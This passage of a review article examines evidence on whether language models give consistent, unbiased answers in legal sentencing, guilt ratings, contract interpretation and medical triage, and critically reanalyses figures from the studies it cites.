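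On some tasks, an answer that a model gives every time is more likely to be correct. *Assessing the Accuracy and Reliability of Large Language Models in Psychiatry* reports that GPT-4 gave the same answer on all ten trials for 90% of the exam questions it got right and only 25% of those it got wrong. Consistency is a weaker sign of accuracy when a model leans in one direction, as GPT-5.2 did on the telephone cases by recommending too much urgency. It was wrong on 12 of the 40 calls on which its answer never changed. The correct answers came from one commercial set of nursing guidelines, so some of those errors may be defensible caution. But a telephone service that sent a nurse only the calls on which the answer changed would have reviewed 10 calls and missed all 12 of those errors.

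## Do legally irrelevant facts change verdicts and sentences?

Legally irrelevant facts change models' sentences and guilt ratings, but most of the measured changes are small, and the same fact can shift different models' answers in opposite directions. The order of the evidence has the clearest effect, though it is much weaker in the newer of the two models tested. Some studies also vary facts that a court could properly consider, such as the value of the stolen goods, so some of the bias they report may be sound judgment.

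### One changed sentence in a Chinese judgment

*LLMs on Trial* (Hu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest test. The researchers varied one sentence at a time in 1,100 Chinese criminal judgments, producing 177,100 versions that covered 65 factors. Some factors concerned the crime and the people involved, such as the defendant's sex or the victim's religion. Others concerned the proceedings, such as the judge's age or whether the court broadcast the trial online. The researchers prompted 16 models, all released between January 2024 and January 2025, to act as a judge and give a sentence in months. They left out cases in which the law makes a factor relevant, such as the defendant's occupation in a bribery case.

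They used three measures:

- Inconsistency is the flip rate when the factor changes.
- Bias is a directional shift towards longer sentences for one version of the fact.
- Imbalanced inaccuracy means that the model's sentences are further from the real court's for one group than for another.

The researchers measured bias with a regression that compares versions of the same judgment, so differences in the seriousness of the crimes cancel out. It estimates the average percentage change in the sentence when the legally irrelevant fact changes. The researchers counted how many of 96 such comparisons were statistically significant for each model. At their looser threshold, chance alone would produce about 10. With the temperature at 0, 14 of the 15 models had between 19 and 39 significant results, and LFM 40B had 12.

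Imbalanced inaccuracy adds less information than it seems to. The study compares every version of a case with the same real sentence, because a real court sentenced only the original defendant. If the sentences a model gives are already too harsh, any fact that lengthens them also increases the model's error, so the same bias appears in both measures.

### How often the sentence changed

The paper's text gives the average inconsistency at temperature 0 as both "over 15%" and about 18%, but the figures in its results table average 20.6%. Two models account for the difference: DeepSeek R1-32B, which changed its answer in 55% of cases, and LFM 40B, which did so in 59%. Leaving out both gives an average of 15.0%, and leaving out only one gives about 18%. The median, 17.3%, better represents a typical model.

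This measure does not separate the effect of a changed fact from variation between runs of the same prompt. Hu and colleagues ran some prompts three times while developing their test, but they do not report how often identical prompts gave different answers. Their results suggest that this can happen often. Average inconsistency across 13 models was about 67% at temperature 1, and Amazon's Nova Lite rose from 19% at temperature 0 to 84% at temperature 1. The changed facts were the same at both temperatures, so most of the increase must come from random sampling. Some variation probably remains at temperature 0, especially in DeepSeek R1-32B, which reasons at length before answering. The measure also appears to count all changes in the answer equally, so a change from 36 to 37 months counts as much as one from 36 to 120.

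The bias results are more reliable, because random variation should largely cancel out. The table converts some of the regression results into percentages.

| Changed fact | GLM 4 | GLM 4 Flash | Qwen2.5 7B | Gemini 1.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defendant is a woman, not a man | 3% shorter | 6% longer | 11% longer | 11% longer |
| Defendant is from an ethnic minority, not Han Chinese | 2% longer | 9% shorter | 10% shorter | 12% shorter |
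| Defendant has no savings, not a million yuan | 5% shorter | 11% shorter | No significant effect | 5% shorter |

For a three-year sentence, 11% is about four months. That matters to a defendant, but it is small compared with the models' overall error. Their sentences differed from the real ones by 65 months on average, from 46 months for DeepSeek R1-32B to 111 for LFM 40B. The average error was 219% of the real sentence. A sentence that is too short can be wrong by at most 100%, so the models must often have been far too harsh.

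The level of the court could be indirectly relevant. Several models gave longer sentences when a higher court heard the case, but higher courts usually hear more serious cases, so a model could treat the court's level as a clue to facts that the summary leaves out. The effect of the judge's savings is harder to justify. GLM 4, GLM 4 Flash and Qwen2.5 7B gave sentences 6% to 7% longer when the judge was described as having no savings instead of a million yuan. Chinese judgments do not normally record a judge's wealth, so the models are unlikely to have learned this pattern from court records.

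### Are more accurate models more biased?

Hu and colleagues found that models whose sentences were closer to the real ones showed a larger number of significant biases. They suggest that a model that learns to predict real sentences also learns the prejudices behind them. Microsoft's Phi 4 fits this explanation, with the second-smallest error (48 months) and the largest number of significant biases (39). DeepSeek R1-32B doesn't fit, because it had the smallest error but only 22 significant biases.

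Across the 15 models at temperature 0, those with larger average errors tended to have fewer significant biases (correlation −0.70). This result depends heavily on LFM 40B, which had by far the largest error and the fewest biases. Without it, the correlation weakens to −0.42, which could be due to chance with only 14 models.

Noise is another possible explanation. Random variation in a model's answers is likely to raise its average error and makes a bias of a given size harder to detect, so an erratic model will tend to look both less accurate and less biased. Comparing the sizes of the biases, rather than how many are statistically significant, would help to separate the two explanations.

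The study also found no sign that newer or larger models were fairer. The newest model it tested dates from January 2025, so this is weak evidence about current models.

### Sex, race and birthplace

Hu and colleagues report that their models' biases tend to match those of human courts, including leniency towards women, but three of the four models in the table above gave women longer sentences. This may be partly because the changed statement sometimes contradicted the rest of the judgment, and the researchers instructed the models to trust the changed statement. Most criminal defendants are men, so "Defendant is female" probably caused more contradictions than "Defendant is male".

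Two small studies avoided this problem by writing their own cases. Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka (2025), in *Bias or Justice?*, wrote Polish indictments for the theft of a smartphone and changed one characteristic of the accused at a time. Mixtral 8x7B gave men an average of 8.9 months and women 6.6, but the difference was not statistically significant. The gaps for Llama 3.3 70B and Gemma 2 9B were smaller and also not significant. The only significant difference by sex was in Llama's suspended sentences, which averaged 23.4 months for men and 20.9 for women.

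The same team's later study, *Analyzing LLM Sentencing Variability in Theft Indictments* (Struniawski, Kozera and Konopka, 2025), again found no significant difference by sex. Llama 2 gave men 5.7 months and women 5.5, and Mixtral gave them 7.5 and 6.8. The abstract reports disparities in the treatment of women with children, but the results section contains no test that shows them.

The lack of a sex effect in Mixtral's sentences is weak evidence of fairness, because the sentences also showed no significant relationship with the value of the stolen item, which ranged from 1,000 to 10,000 złoty. The researchers designed the study assuming that value should not matter, but their conclusion describes it as legally relevant. If it is relevant, Mixtral's sentences should have varied with it. For Llama, the paper reports that the average sentence rose from 5.28 to 5.90 months as the item's value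 increased. It reports the same averages and the same correlation for an increase in the number of children from none to five. One set of figures is probably a copying error, so neither result is reliable.

Random variation may also have hidden real effects. In the smartphone study, Mixtral's sentences for men ranged from 0 to 40 months, although the indictments differed only in the name of the accused. With 50 to 100 indictments in each experiment, a difference of a month or two would be easy to miss.

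The smartphone study did find differences by birthplace and education. Gemma gave sentences of 4.5 months to women born in Warsaw and 2.4 months to women born in Middle Eastern or African cities. Mixtral gave 5.3 months to defendants with a law degree and 8.0 months to those with a technical secondary education, but the two groups also had different jobs and wages. Struniawski and colleagues compared many pairs of groups without correcting for the number of tests, so some of these differences may be due to chance. The birthplace figures for Mixtral are almost identical to those for Llama, which suggests another copying error.

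*LLMs as Jurors* (Sun, Zappalà and colleagues, 2025) found that language models were harsher on White defendants than on Black ones, as human mock jurors had been in an earlier experiment. The paper repeated that experiment with GPT-4o, OpenAI's o1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, collecting 2,304 responses. Each model read versions of a sexual assault case in which the defendant was Black or White, of high or low social status, and accused by one person or five, after a delay of 5, 20 or 35 years. The models also rated guilt higher when there were more accusers or the delay was shorter. These two effects are easier to defend than the effect of race, because further accusations can support the first accusation and memories fade, although many courts restrict evidence of other accusations.

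Several of these effects favour groups that often fare worse in court, including poor defendants, ethnic minorities, people born abroad and Black defendants. Lee and colleagues found a similar pattern in triage. The pattern has exceptions, such as the shorter sentences for law graduates, and none of the legal studies tested its cause.

### When the incriminating evidence comes last

The order of two pieces of evidence should not affect how likely the defendant is to be guilty. If $G$ is the incriminating evidence and $I$ the exonerating evidence, the odds of guilt are

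$$\frac{P(\text{guilty}\mid G,I)}{P(\text{innocent}\mid G,I)}=\frac{P(\text{guilty})}{P(\text{innocent})}\times\frac{P(G,I\mid \text{guilty})}{P(G,I\mid \text{innocent})}$$

The last term depends on both pieces together, so it is the same whichever one the judge reads first.

*Legal Decision Biases in GPT* (Bessis, Wills and colleagues, 2026) tested this with simplified versions of six real Polish criminal cases. Each began with the charges, followed by a passage suggesting guilt and another suggesting innocence, in either order. GPT-4o and GPT-5.2 rated the probability of guilt from 1 (definitely innocent) to 10 (definitely guilty). They always gave a rating at the end, and in half the conditions they also gave one after the first passage. Each model completed 720 trials at temperature 1, and a repeat at 0.2 produced almost the same pattern.

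The human ratings come from an earlier experiment in which 120 people in Poland made 715 final judgments on the same cases. The participants included judges, prosecutors, defence lawyers and people with no legal background.

| Who rated | Interim rating | Exonerating evidence last | Incriminating evidence last | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | No | 3.54 | 4.77 | 1.23 |
| GPT-4o | Yes | 4.24 | 6.04 | 1.80 |
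| GPT-5.2 | No | 4.79 | 5.02 | 0.23 |
| GPT-5.2 | Yes | 4.75 | 5.35 | 0.60 |
| Humans | No | 4.54 | 5.38 | 0.84 |
| Humans | Yes | 4.00 | 5.77 | 1.77 |

Guilt ratings were higher in every row when the incriminating evidence came last. Without an interim rating, the effect was larger in GPT-4o than in the human participants and much smaller in GPT-5.2.

The raw difference of 0.23 for GPT-5.2 could easily be chance, because its standard error, estimated from the spread of the ratings, is about 0.25. Some cases looked far more incriminating than others, and random assignment gave each condition a slightly different mix of the six. After adjusting for this mix, the researchers found a highly significant order effect in GPT-5.2. But that result combines trials with and without an interim rating, and the effect was significantly larger in the trials with one. The evidence that order affects GPT-5.2's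 answer when it gives a single rating is therefore fairly weak.

It is also unclear whether the models respond to the order of the evidence or to its distance from the question, since the evidence that comes last is also closest to the question in the prompt. Bessis and colleagues suggest adding filler text in future tests to separate the two explanations. The practical problem is the same either way for someone who uses a model to review a case file.

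### The effect of an interim rating

An interim rating adds no evidence, so it should not change the final one. It raised GPT-4o's final rating by 0.70 when the exonerating evidence came last and by 1.27 when the incriminating evidence came last. GPT-5.2's final rating hardly changed (−0.04) when the exonerating evidence came last, but rose by 0.33 when the incriminating evidence did. In people, an interim rating moved the final rating towards whichever evidence came last, lowering it by 0.54 when that evidence was exonerating and raising it by 0.39 when it was incriminating.

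GPT-5.2's pattern looks closer to the human one, but the comparison is inconclusive. A combined analysis found that the average effect of the interim rating differed among the two models and the human participants. It found no significant difference among them in how that effect depended on the order of the evidence (p = 0.35).

GPT-4o may have anchored on its interim rating. This could explain its results when the incriminating evidence came first, because the interim rating would then usually be high. Anchoring does not explain the results when the exonerating evidence came first. The interim rating should then usually be low and pull the final rating down, but GPT-4o's final rating went up by more than a point. The researchers propose asking an interim question unrelated to guilt, which would show whether the extra step alone has this effect.

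Legal staff could easily create this situation by asking a model for a preliminary view before giving it the rest of the file. Three alternative instructions, discussed in a later section, did not remove the order effect in either model.

A higher guilt rating does not necessarily lead to a conviction. In the experiment by Sun and colleagues, the models rated the probability of guilt at 64 out of 100 on average, compared with 59 for the human jurors, but they convicted in 21% of cases and the humans in 49%. The models apparently required a higher probability before convicting. A shift from 4.77 to 6.04 on a ten-point scale might therefore change few verdicts, unless the case was close to the model's threshold.

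### Sympathetic victims and prestigious defendants

People tend to see the victim of a wrong as a better person than an otherwise identical person who wasn't wronged. *Assessing Cognitive Biases in LLMs for Judicial Decision Support* (Liu, 2026) tested five models for this effect, running each prompt ten times. In one pair of stories, a student lends her tablet to a classmate, who either returns it or breaks it. The models rated the owner's moral character 0.5 to 1.9 points higher on a nine-point scale when the classmate broke the tablet, compared with 0.5 points higher in a human study.

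In a more serious scenario, a man sexually assaults a woman who either never consented or consented at first and then withdrew her consent. Human participants rated the woman who had first consented about 0.9 points lower than the woman who never consented. ChatGPT 5 Instant and ChatGPT 5 Thinking gave both women 9.0, the highest possible score, so the scale could have hidden a small difference. The other three models refused to answer at least one version.

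Liu also tested halo effects, in which prestige influences an unrelated judgment:

- In a discrimination case, the models ordered a prestigious company to pay about 1.6 to 3 times as much as an ordinary one. The human benchmark was 3 times.
- For stealing from patients, DeepSeek V3.1 gave a doctor about a year more in prison than a receptionist. The other three models that answered showed gaps of about three months or less, in both directions, compared with eight months in the human study.
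- Changing an expert witness's university from Ohio State to Yale lowered the models' ratings of how likely a death sentence was by 0.1 to 0.6 points out of 10. In the human study the difference was 1.5 points.

The facts varied in the first two comparisons could be legally relevant. Employees of a prestigious company may have lost higher pay, and a court can reasonably treat a doctor's theft from patients as a greater breach of trust. The witness's university is a better test of an irrelevant fact, and it had only a small effect. With only ten runs per prompt, small differences between models could easily be due to chance.

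Sympathy had almost no effect when a rule dictated the outcome, as in the tests by Chun and Elkins described in the first section. A detail can more easily affect sentences and damages. A later section considers whether sympathy also sways real judges.

### What the defendant says to the jury

Some lawyers have begun to rehearse trials in front of simulated jurors. Wu (2026), in *When Does Defendant Statement Matter?*, tested 20 models in this role with 500 invented US criminal cases meant to be hard to decide. GPT-5.4 wrote the cases, and a practising lawyer checked them. Each case had 12 juror profiles, ranging from strongly conservative to strongly liberal, and two defendants with different backgrounds. Each simulated juror gave a verdict with and without an emotional statement from the defendant. A legal expert had ranked the possible verdicts from 0 (not guilty) to 15 (guilty of the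 most serious crime).

The statement left the verdict's severity unchanged in 68% to 86% of comparisons, depending on the model. Averaged over all cases, it made verdicts more severe in 15 of the 20 models and less severe in five. The largest average changes were 0.55 points towards leniency in Gemini 3 Flash and 0.59 points towards severity in Qwen3. Some simulated jurors treated remorse as an admission of guilt.

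The study does not report how often a verdict changed when the same prompt was run twice. For GPT-5.4, the statement lowered the severity in 8.3% of comparisons and raised it in 8.8%, a nearly even split that random variation could produce. Random variation is a less likely explanation for Gemini 3 Flash, where the statement lowered the severity in 15.0% of comparisons and raised it in only 5.3%.

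A defendant's statement can also be legally relevant. In one case, a woman accused of concealing a murder weapon said she was protecting her family from retaliation. A simulated juror who had convicted her without seeing the statement acquitted her after reading it. Fear of retaliation can support a defence of duress, so the juror may have been responding to evidence rather than emotion.

In most models, the statement helped a defendant more when the simulated juror's politics suited the defendant's background, and no model showed a significant effect in the opposite direction. Conservative jurors also chose more severe verdicts than liberal ones. But the prompt had told the model to play a juror with those politics, so these results show how models imitate partisan people, not whether they would favour such defendants when asked to judge impartially. Wu could test that by running the same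 cases without a juror profile.

### Public anger as evidence

A model that can search the web may also read public opinion about a dispute. In *LLM Safety in Judicial AI*, Xie, He and colleagues tested how such opinion affects models' decisions in 10,000 Chinese labour cases from 2019 to 2021. They collected about 310,000 comments from the video platform Douyin, sorted them by topic and gave the models summary figures, such as the number of comments and the share that were negative. On each main topic, between 74% and 86% of the comments were negative. The table shows each model's average compensation award as a multiple of the court's.

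| Model | Without public opinion | With public opinion |
|---|---|---|
| Farui-plus | 1.85 | 3.87 |
| ChatGLM-4-9B | 2.26 | 2.46 |
| DeepSeek V2.5 | 1.40 | 1.48 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1.82 | 2.65 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.52 | 1.78 |

All five models awarded more when given the figures, but the increase varied greatly. The averages may exaggerate the typical change because one extreme case can raise them a lot. If a court awarded 1,000 yuan and a model awarded 20,000, that case would count as 20 times the court's award.

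The prompt without public opinion also included instructions to decide strictly under labour law. In the other prompt, the opinion figures replaced the original judicial context, so the higher awards could come partly from the missing context. To isolate the effect of public anger, Xie and colleagues would need to keep the legal instructions in both prompts and compare the labour comments with equally long figures about an unrelated subject, such as the weather.

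## Do models apply a legal text the same way when the question is reworded?

Rewording a question often changes how models apply a legal text, although GPT-5 is relatively steady when it reasons before answering. Courts have to apply a legal text whenever a case depends on whether certain facts fall under a word in a statute or contract. A sentencing judge can choose from a range, but a question like whether an insurance policy covers an accident usually has a yes-or-no answer.

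### Asking a chatbot what "landscaping" means

James Snell, a landscaper, installed a ground-level trampoline in a client's backyard. The client sued him, and his insurer refused to defend him because the policy covered only landscaping. In *James Snell v. United Specialty Insurance Company* (Branch, 2024), a US federal court decided the appeal on a different ground, which was that Snell had stated in his insurance application that his work did not include recreational or playground equipment.

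Judge Kevin Newsom agreed with the result but wrote separately about the word "landscaping". American judges often give a legal text its ordinary meaning, the one an ordinary reader would take from it. *Beyond Words* (Scher, 2025) describes how Newsom first tried dictionaries. One definition seemed to require natural features and another an aesthetic purpose, but he thought walkways and regrading a yard were landscaping too. He then asked ChatGPT, which defined landscaping as altering land for "aesthetic or practical purposes". This matched his own sense of the word.

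*Against AI Jurisprudence* (Pruss and Allen, 2025) sets out Newsom's reasons for taking such answers seriously. He argued that models learn from huge amounts of everyday language, take context into account, and are available to anyone. He also thought them "probably less vulnerable to manipulation than dictionaries and canons", at least when judges document their research. He proposed them as one tool among several and opposed judges mechanically applying a model's answer. He conceded that models can invent things and that lawyers or judges might try to manipulate them. He also conceded that models learn little from speech that never reaches the internet, so they may miss how some groups talk.

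Newsom returned to the subject a few months later, in the case of a robber who had pointed a gun at a cashier. Federal sentencing guidelines call for a higher sentence if a robber "physically restrained" someone. Writing for the court, Rosenbaum (2024) upheld the increase because the court's own precedent required it. Newsom asked three chatbots for the phrase's ordinary meaning, ten times each. The definitions varied slightly but consistently required bodily contact or a physical device, which counted against the increase. According to AEI's *The Judiciary, Generative AI, and Ordinary Meanings*, Newsom argued that the small differences should not trouble judges because they resemble the variation in everyday speech.

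Newsom asked the same question every time, so those 30 answers show how much responses vary between runs and between chatbots, but not whether the wording matters. In *Large Language Models for Legal Interpretation?*, Waldon, Schneider and colleagues slightly reworded his two requests for a definition and got models to give opposing answers. They were looking for wordings that would do this, so their result shows that a determined lawyer could find one, but not how often a rewording made in good faith would change the answer.

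In the trampoline case, Newsom had also asked ChatGPT directly whether installing an in-ground trampoline is landscaping, and it answered that it can be considered part of landscaping. ChatGPT's definition of the word left the question open. Such a trampoline arguably alters the land for a practical purpose, but the definition's examples were plants, paths, fences and water features. With the direct question, the model does more of the judge's work, because it has to apply the word to the facts as well as define it.

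### One question in nine wordings

In *Prompting from the bench*, Purushothama, Min and colleagues (2025) asked models to apply the text themselves in 138 short disputes based on real insurance contracts. In one, Steve's policy covers accessories in or on his car, and an accident damages his GPS navigation system. The model had to say whether the policy covers the loss, considering how ordinary English speakers would understand "accessory".

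The researchers put each of 138 disputes to 15 models in nine wordings. They compared the probabilities of the possible first words of the answer, such as "yes" and "no", so random sampling did not affect the results. The table shows the nine wordings, slightly shortened, for a dispute modelled on Snell's. The last column shows how often each wording produced the minority answer across all disputes and models. The minority answer is the one a model gave to fewer of the nine wordings of that dispute.

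| Question | Answer that means "covered" | Gave the minority answer |
|---|---|---|
| Is John covered: yes or no? | Yes | 9% |
| Is John covered: no or yes? | Yes | 13% |
| Is John not covered: yes or no? | No | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is covered? | Yes | 24% |
| Do you agree that John is not covered? | No | 50% |
| Do you disagree that John is covered? | No | 61% |
| Do you disagree that John is not covered? | Yes | 44% |
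| Options: A. Covered. B. Not covered. | A | 39% |
| Options: A. Not covered. B. Covered. | B | 24% |

Models gave the same judgment under all nine wordings in only 9 of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute. GPT-4 was the most consistent model, giving the same judgment under at least seven of the nine wordings in 125 of the 138 disputes. But it gave the same judgment under all nine in only five disputes, so a lawyer choosing among these wordings could have obtained either answer from GPT-4 in the other 133.

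The published counts also give a flip rate, which is how often two different wordings picked at random produced different judgments. It was 31% for GPT-4 and 47% for all 15 models together, compared with the 50% expected from coin tosses.

Much of this inconsistency probably comes from models that tend to give a particular answer whatever the question. A model that ignored the dispute and always replied "yes" or "A" would find John covered in five wordings and not covered in four. The smallest Llama model trained to follow instructions split five to four in 129 of the 138 disputes. On the plain yes-or-no question, six models each gave the same answer in at least 127 disputes, and three of them gave it in all 138. These models are useless for the task, and their results are weak evidence of how a capable model responds to a change of wording.

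Some of the wordings would also confuse people. The researchers acknowledge that humans find it hard to disagree with a negative statement, and this wording moved GPT-4's probabilities furthest from its answers to the plain question. In everyday English, a bare "no" to "Is John not covered?" could mean that he is covered or that he isn't. The researchers compared the models with people who did not answer all nine versions, so we can't tell from the study how much of the inconsistency is specific to models.

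The simpler changes are better evidence. Listing "not covered" before "covered" doesn't make the question harder, but the two orders produced the minority answer at rates of 39% and 24%. Even without the four wordings that most often produced minority answers, the remaining five agreed in only 33% of cases.

### Do models read a policy as people do?

An earlier survey had put the same disputes to more than 1,300 American native speakers of English, with about 30 answers per dispute. Purushothama and colleagues checked whether each model leaned further towards "covered" on disputes where more people had said "covered". They measured the fit with $R^2$, the share of the variation in people's answers that a straight-line relationship with the model's answers explains. Even with the best wording for each model, only GPT-4 (0.60) and the instruction-tuned Llama 70B (0.52) exceeded 0.5, both on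 the plain yes-or-no question.

Instruction tuning is further training on examples of requests and suitable responses. It helped the 70B Llama model, whose best $R^2$ without it was 0.25. But its effect on the answers was erratic. On the plain question, tuning cut the number of disputes in which Llama 8B found coverage from 80 to none and raised the number for Gemma 7B from 39 to 131. In 84 of the disputes, a majority of people found coverage.

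The researchers also used GPT-4's probabilities to predict what most people had said. These predictions were right 83% of the time, compared with 61% for always predicting "covered". The 83% somewhat overstates the accuracy, because the researchers used the people's responses to choose the cut-off between the two answers.

One of GPT-4's largest disagreements with the people surveyed was over a policy covering damage from a sudden flow of water from an "internal source". In the scenario, a sculptor named Belinda fills her bathtub with paint, and the tub cracks. Only 17% of people thought the policy covered the damage, but GPT-4 strongly favoured coverage. The prompt may have contributed, because the researchers had added a line to the original scenario asking the model to consider how people would understand "internal source". A bathtub is plainly an internal source, but paint is not water,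 so GPT-4 may have answered a narrower question than the people did.

Whether 83% is good enough depends on what a judge would otherwise rely on. Purushothama and colleagues argue that a judge should hesitate to trust a tool that is wrong about one time in six. They also describe a 2025 study by Eric Martínez, who used disputes from decided US cases and found that GPT-4 matched the majority of laypeople on 78% of them. Martínez concluded that models can track lay opinion at least as well as courts do. If he is right, the model's errors don't justify relying on the judge's intuition instead, but its answers still shouldn't be treated as survey results.

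Whether models agree with judges is a separate question from whether they answer consistently, and there is little evidence on it. Scher asked GPT-4 Turbo whether the disputed text in eight federal appeals was ambiguous. Courts that find a text clear often consider nothing beyond it. The model disagreed with the court in four of the eight cases, but with so few cases, the true rate of disagreement could be anywhere from about 16% to 84%. Judges also differ over how clear a text must be before they call it unambiguous, so some of the disagreement may come from different thresholds rather than different readings of the text.

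Purushothama and colleagues deliberately chose models with little training beyond initial text prediction, except for GPT-4. Newsom's argument relies on the breadth of that initial training, and the results show that breadth alone does not produce steady or humanlike answers. The results are weaker evidence about the chatbots a judge would use in 2026. In a follow-up by Petersen, Purushothama and Schneider (2026), summarised in the later version of the paper, GPT-5 was relatively robust to rewording when it reasoned before answering, but its answers still did not correlate well with people's.

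### Rewriting the whole dispute

A judge or lawyer who describes a case to a chatbot chooses how to word both the facts and the question. Jonathan Choi's *Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models Are Unreliable Judges* (2025), as described by Purushothama and colleagues, tested whether such wording affects the answer. Choi took five contract disputes from earlier work by the law professors David Hoffman and Yonathan Arbel, who had used 20 machine-written rewordings. He had Claude 3.5 write 2,000 versions of each dispute, including the question and the disputed term, and measured how the relative probability of the two possible answers changed. The results varied considerably with wording across several models, training methods and ways of extracting an answer.

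Choi's 2,000 versions show the spread of a model's answers in far more detail than a nine-wording test can. But they all came from five disputes, so they are weak evidence of how common the problem is across contracts. Purushothama and colleagues also point out that some of the rewrites changed the wording substantially. Some answers may therefore have changed because the facts did, as with the rewritten patient messages discussed earlier. The nine fixed wordings avoid this problem, but they include some that no judge would use.

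*Beyond Expert Benchmarks* changes only the description of the facts and keeps the original instructions and scoring. The researchers rewrote cases from LegalBench, a collection of legal reasoning tasks, in calm everyday language, then rewrote that version in the language of a distressed person. Comparing the two versions helps separate the effect of emotion from the loss of legal vocabulary. The effect of rewording depended on the area of law and the model, and one of the three frontier models tested was almost completely robust.

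### The choices behind an answer

Pruss and Allen argue that using a model hides a judge's discretion without removing it. Someone has to choose the model, the wording and how much of the context to include, and any of these choices can decide the outcome. Judges already "shop" for the dictionary definition that suits them, and Pruss and Allen expect "LLM-shopping" to follow.

The choice of context is the hardest to make neutral. In 2020, the US Supreme Court decided whether a 1964 ban on discrimination because of "sex" protected gay and transgender employees. Justices who all claimed to follow the ordinary meaning of the text disagreed about whether public attitudes in 1964 were relevant to that meaning. A prompt must either mention those attitudes or omit them, and each choice favours a different side of the dispute.

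Pruss and Allen accept that judges might be more consistent with one another if they all used one model and one agreed method of prompting, but argue that this would move the hidden choices to the companies that select the training data and design the model. They also doubt that researchers can find a neutral prompt by testing. Christoph Engel and Richard McAdams tried several prompts on the rule "no vehicles in the park" and settled on asking GPT to estimate how many people in an existing survey would call each object a vehicle. Pruss and Allen object that this only recreates a result the researchers already had. Their objection would be much weaker if the same prompt predicted survey answers about words that the researchers had not used to choose it.

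They also object that even a perfect prediction of public opinion would not be a legal judgment, because the legal test is what a reasonable reader would understand, and it is a judge's job to decide that. They would tolerate a judge asking a model what "vehicle" means and treating the answer as flawed evidence, but not asking it whether a parent with a stroller broke the rule. This distinction is hard to maintain in practice, since a judge could ask whether a stroller is a vehicle and get nearly the same answer.

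Scher raises the procedural concern that a judge who relies on a chatbot may be engaging in an improper ex parte communication (one made without the parties' involvement). The evidence on wording strengthens this concern, because parties who never see the judge's prompt cannot show that an equally fair wording would have produced the opposite answer. Courts may face this issue most often in insurance disputes. Colorado Lawyer's *The Plain and Ordinary Meaning of Insurance Contracts* (2026) discusses it, starting from Newsom's trampoline opinion.

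### Would asking in many wordings help?

Defenders of the practice can reply that a judge should ask the question in many wordings and report how the answers split. This would make selective quotation much harder. Suppose a model favours the insurer in a fraction $q$ of reasonable wordings. If the wordings behave independently, the chance that a lawyer who tries $n$ of them finds at least one favourable answer is

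$$1-(1-q)^n$$

With $q = 0.2$ and ten attempts, the chance of getting at least one favourable answer is about 89%. A lawyer who reported only a favourable answer, rather than all ten answers, would mislead the court by hiding that the model usually favoured the other side.

The split still depends on who writes the wordings. The model that always says "yes" would look evenly divided on the nine wordings in the table, but unanimous if every question asked whether John "is covered". Wordings, unlike voters in a poll, have no natural population from which to draw a fair sample. A court could reduce the problem by letting each side submit an equal number of wordings before anyone runs them, which would also answer part of Scher's concern.

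Disclosure is easier to defend than the claim that a lopsided split shows what ordinary people understand. Neither Choi nor Purushothama and colleagues tested whether models are more accurate when the wordings agree, but the GPT-4 results give some reason to doubt the claim. GPT-4 mispredicted the majority view in about 23 of the 138 disputes, and only 13 disputes had fewer than seven of the nine wordings in agreement, so at least ten or so of the errors occurred where seven or more wordings agreed. The GPT-5 follow-up gives further reason for doubt, because its answers were steadier but didn't match people's well.

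Harvard Law School's *Can ChatGPT replace judges?* describes a student's experiments on whether popular models could pass as an "ordinary reader". The student, Chen, has a supervisor who suggested that researchers develop a standard test for this. Such a test could include the missing comparison by putting new disputes to people and to a model in many wordings, then checking whether a 90–10 split in the model's answers across wordings matches a similar split among people's answers.

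In *Contract MadLibs*, Hoffman describes an experiment in which he and Arbel hid negotiated terms in real agreements and asked people and models to fill in the blanks. Because the terms the parties agreed to are known, researchers could vary the wording and test whether a model is right more often when its answers stay the same. They would need to report results for difficult contracts separately. Nielsen and Swoopes warn that judges may rely on models most in hard cases, where judges are least certain and models may be more likely to fail.

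## Are models less consistent than doctors and judges?

Some models are less consistent than doctors when a patient's message changes tone, but models generally follow the law and ignore sympathetic facts more consistently than judges do. These comparisons are hard to interpret because the studies measure people and models differently. They usually measure whether repeated runs of the same model agree, but whether different doctors or judges agree. Two judges who disagree may each be consistent in their own decisions.

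### Doctors and models reading the same cases

*Sense and Sensitivity* (Gourabathina, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct medical comparison and a follow-up to the tests of typos and capitals described earlier. It gave patient cases to ten physicians and five models and asked the same three questions as the earlier study, about home care, clinician visits and resources such as tests. GPT-4o had rewritten the cases to swap or remove the patient's sex, and had made the tone of some patients' messages slightly more colourful or more uncertain. In one example, "My arms sometimes hurt when I sneeze" became "My arms really sometimes hurt when I sneeze".

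Three physicians read each original case, and the researchers treated the majority answer as correct. The table shows accuracy averaged over the three questions. The last column shows the average change in accuracy over all four kinds of rewrite, using only cases in which the physicians' majority answer stayed the same after the rewrite.

| Who answered | Original cases | Sex swapped | Colourful tone | Uncertain tone | Change where the physicians' majority held (points) |
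|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Physicians | 90.5% | 88.2% | 83.6% | 86.1% | +0.8 |
| GPT-4o | 91.7% | 88.7% | 79.9% | 81.6% | −3.6 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89.7% | 87.2% | 82.4% | 81.0% | −3.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 89.9% | 80.3% | 70.9% | 71.9% | −13.0 |
| MedGemma 27B | 74.2% | 71.9% | 70.2% | 73.3% | −1.3 |

GPT-4o matched the physicians on the original cases but lost more accuracy when the cases were rewritten in a colourful tone. It lost 10.1 points according to the paper's main text, or 11.8 when calculated from the detailed results. Physicians lost 6.9 points under the same tone and Llama lost 7.3, so only part of GPT-4o's loss can be extra sensitivity. The tone rewrites also came from only two of the four question sets, so the rewritten cases may have been harder to begin with than the average original case.

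Part of the physicians' loss comes from the scoring. The physicians who read an original case helped decide its correct answer, but different physicians read the rewrites. Suppose three physicians read the original, and every physician picks the more popular answer 90% of the time. Each of the three would agree with their majority 91% of the time, but a new reader would agree with it only 88% of the time, even if the text were identical. The physicians' loss of about 2 points when the patient's sex changed is no larger than this 3-point gap, so it is not evidence that they responded to sex.

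The last column compares each rewrite with its own original, which avoids the problem of unequal cases. Gourabathina and colleagues added it in case some rewrites had changed the medical facts. An important change is less likely if most physicians still give the same answer. But this selection favours physicians because it removes the cases in which their majority answer changed. Keeping only the cases in which GPT-4o's answer stayed the same would make GPT-4o look perfectly consistent and the physicians look inconsistent.

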